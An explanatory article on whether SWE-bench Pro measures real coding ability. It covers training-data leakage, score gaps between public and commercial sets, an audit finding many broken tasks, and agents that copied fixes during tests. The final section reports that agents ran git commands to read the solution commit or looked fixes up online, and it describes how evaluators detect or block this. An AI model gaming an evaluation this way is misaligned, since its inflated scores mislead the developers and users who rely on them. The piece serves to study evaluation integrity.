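Fixes made after the training cutoff can't have leaked, so any gap between permissive and copyleft tasks based on them comes from the tasks themselves. If the gap is larger for older tasks, leakage of permissive code is a likely reason. For example, a model might pass 60% of older permissive tasks and 42% of older copyleft ones, but 45% and 40% of the recent ones. The gap is 18 points for older tasks and 5 for recent ones, so about 13 points of the older gap would come from permissive code leaking while the licence filter kept copyleft code out.

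The comparison depends on the difference in difficulty staying constant over time, and it requires many tasks. With 400 tasks in each of the four groups and scores near 50%, the standard error of the result is about five points. With 100 in each, it is about ten, so a 13-point result would be hard to tell from chance. A result of zero would also be ambiguous, because a developer who ignored licences could have trained on both kinds of code.

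### Reading SWE-bench Pro's scores

SWE-bench Pro has a public set from copyleft projects and a commercial set from private startup code. At launch in September 2025, every model that Deng and colleagues tested on both sets scored lower on the commercial one.

| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
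| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |

Leakage into the public set would produce this pattern, but so would harder commercial tasks. In their paper, Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the complexity of company codebases, but on the project page they present the lower scores as a more realistic measure of generalisation because the code was previously unseen. The data don't show which explanation is right. The two sets come from different projects, and success rates vary so much between projects that another choice of 18 startups might have widened the gap or closed it. A model may also know a public project's documentation and general design without having seen the fix that a task requires.

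Later scores are much higher. Scale AI's public leaderboard listed Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 first in October 2026, with 61.5%. The same model leads Scale AI's commercial leaderboard with 51.5%, according to *SWE-bench Pro*, a page by the software vendor Morph that tracks the benchmark. Developers report higher figures from their own runs. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives 80.3% for Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro*, a page that collects published scores, lists 93.0% for Claude Fable 5.2, a figure Anthropic reported in November. Anthropic does not name the agent software it used for the newer figure, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard scores.

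The gaps between the two sets now vary widely, as these leaderboard scores from 2026 show.

| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% | 23.4% | 22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 9.1% | 33.6 |

In a June 2026 copy of Morph's page, which cites Scale AI's leaderboard, Sonnet 4's commercial score is the same as at launch, but its public score has risen from 17.6% to 42.7%. The public figure apparently comes from a newer run with different settings, so the gap between the two scores does not show that Sonnet 4 had memorised a third of the public tasks. GPT-5's public score rose similarly, from 23.3% to 41.8%. More turns, a larger budget or better agent software can therefore change a score by more than the gap between the public and commercial sets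 at launch. The large gap for Opus 4.5 could have a similar cause.

The best public score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Newer models may have trained on the public tasks, but they are also better at programming and use better agent software. The rise on the commercial set, from 17.8% to 51.5%, is harder to attribute to leakage because that code has never been public. Evaluators did send it to developers' servers during earlier tests, so leakage is still possible, but a large part of the improvement is probably real.

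Deng and colleagues could make a closer comparison with the held-out set, whose tasks also come from copyleft projects, but they have said they will not publish those results on the public leaderboards.

### When the tasks themselves are broken

A benchmark can measure the wrong thing even if it has never leaked. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated these in detail, and a researcher made the final decision on each, judging 200 broken (27.4% of all 731 tasks). Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed every flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%).

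OpenAI describes four main faults. Some tests require details that the instructions don't specify, so they reject correct programs. Some instructions leave out a requirement that a programmer could not reasonably infer. Other instructions are misleading and point towards behaviour that the tests reject. These three faults tend to lower scores, while the fourth, tests that check too little, raises them because incomplete work passes.

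The engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, which could have made them more inclined to find faults. Nobody looked as closely at the other 445 tasks, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher or lower than OpenAI's estimate of about 30%.

The audit also makes Claude Fable 5's score of 80.3% harder to interpret. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, which leaves about 25% with a fault that should make a correct solution fail. A model that passed every other task would score about 75%, so Fable 5 must have passed at least 36 tasks that the engineers thought unfair. It may have inferred the missing details from the surrounding code, or the engineers may have been too strict. But a model could also get the details from the fix itself, in training or during the test. Faulty tasks thus increase the effect of leakage on scores, because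 they penalise capable models that have not seen the answer.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as a result. It attributes many of the faults to old pull requests, whose tests the maintainers wrote to check one particular change. It calls for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for evaluation. Such benchmarks would address both faulty tasks and leaked fixes, but each task would cost more.

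Passing sound tests doesn't guarantee good code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers reviewed patches that five AI models wrote for SWE-bench Verified tasks, along with the original human patches. The maintainers would have rejected many of the patches that passed the automatic tests. A project needs code that its maintainers can accept, so a pass rate can overstate a model's usefulness even if the model solved every problem without recalling the solution from its training data.

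### Copying the answer during the test

A model can also find the answer while it works on the task, however clean its training data was. Git, the system that most projects use to track changes, stores every saved version of the code. SWE-bench Pro gave the agent the project as it stood before the fix, but according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, the folder also contained the full history, including the commit with the solution. Two ordinary commands are enough to find and display it:

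```
git log --all
git show <commit>
```

The first command lists the project's saved changes, including later ones, and the second prints the one the agent selects. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve found copied fixes in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed from two Claude models. Datacurve makes DeepSWE, a competing benchmark, so it had an interest in the result. But the Center for AI Safety confirms in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that the original setup exposed the history, which the center removed before running its own tests.

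Agents with internet access can look up fixes online as well. Hyrax's *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026) describes an audit by Naman Jain at the coding-tool company Cursor. Jain examined 731 transcripts and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved an existing fix in 63% of the tasks it passed. Without the history and internet access, its score fell by 14 points.

Hyrax goes too far in concluding that the benchmark measured lookup speed instead of reasoning. If the original score was close to the 69.2% that Anthropic reported for this model, the retrieved fixes accounted for about 44 points. The score fell by only 14 points, which implies that the model could solve roughly two thirds of those tasks without looking up the answer. Some of the 14 points may also reflect the loss of legitimate help, such as online documentation. Retrieval could still explain part of the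 gap between SWE-bench Pro's public and commercial sets, because a web search can't find fixes to private code.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, removed its version of SWE-bench Pro from its coding index and added DeepSWE in June 2026, soon after Datacurve's findings appeared. The company's *Coding Agent Index Methodology* records the change without giving a reason, so it is unclear whether the copying prompted it.

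Evaluators now either block access to existing solutions or check afterwards for copying. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes deleting all history after the original issue and blocking network access. Artificial Analysis lets agents use the internet in its current test of repository changes, but gives them zero if they look up the project's own solution. A program scans each agent's actions for signs of this, and a language model reviews the less obvious cases. Blocking access is easier to enforce. Checking afterwards lets the agent install packages and read documentation as a programmer would, but the checks may miss a copied answer.
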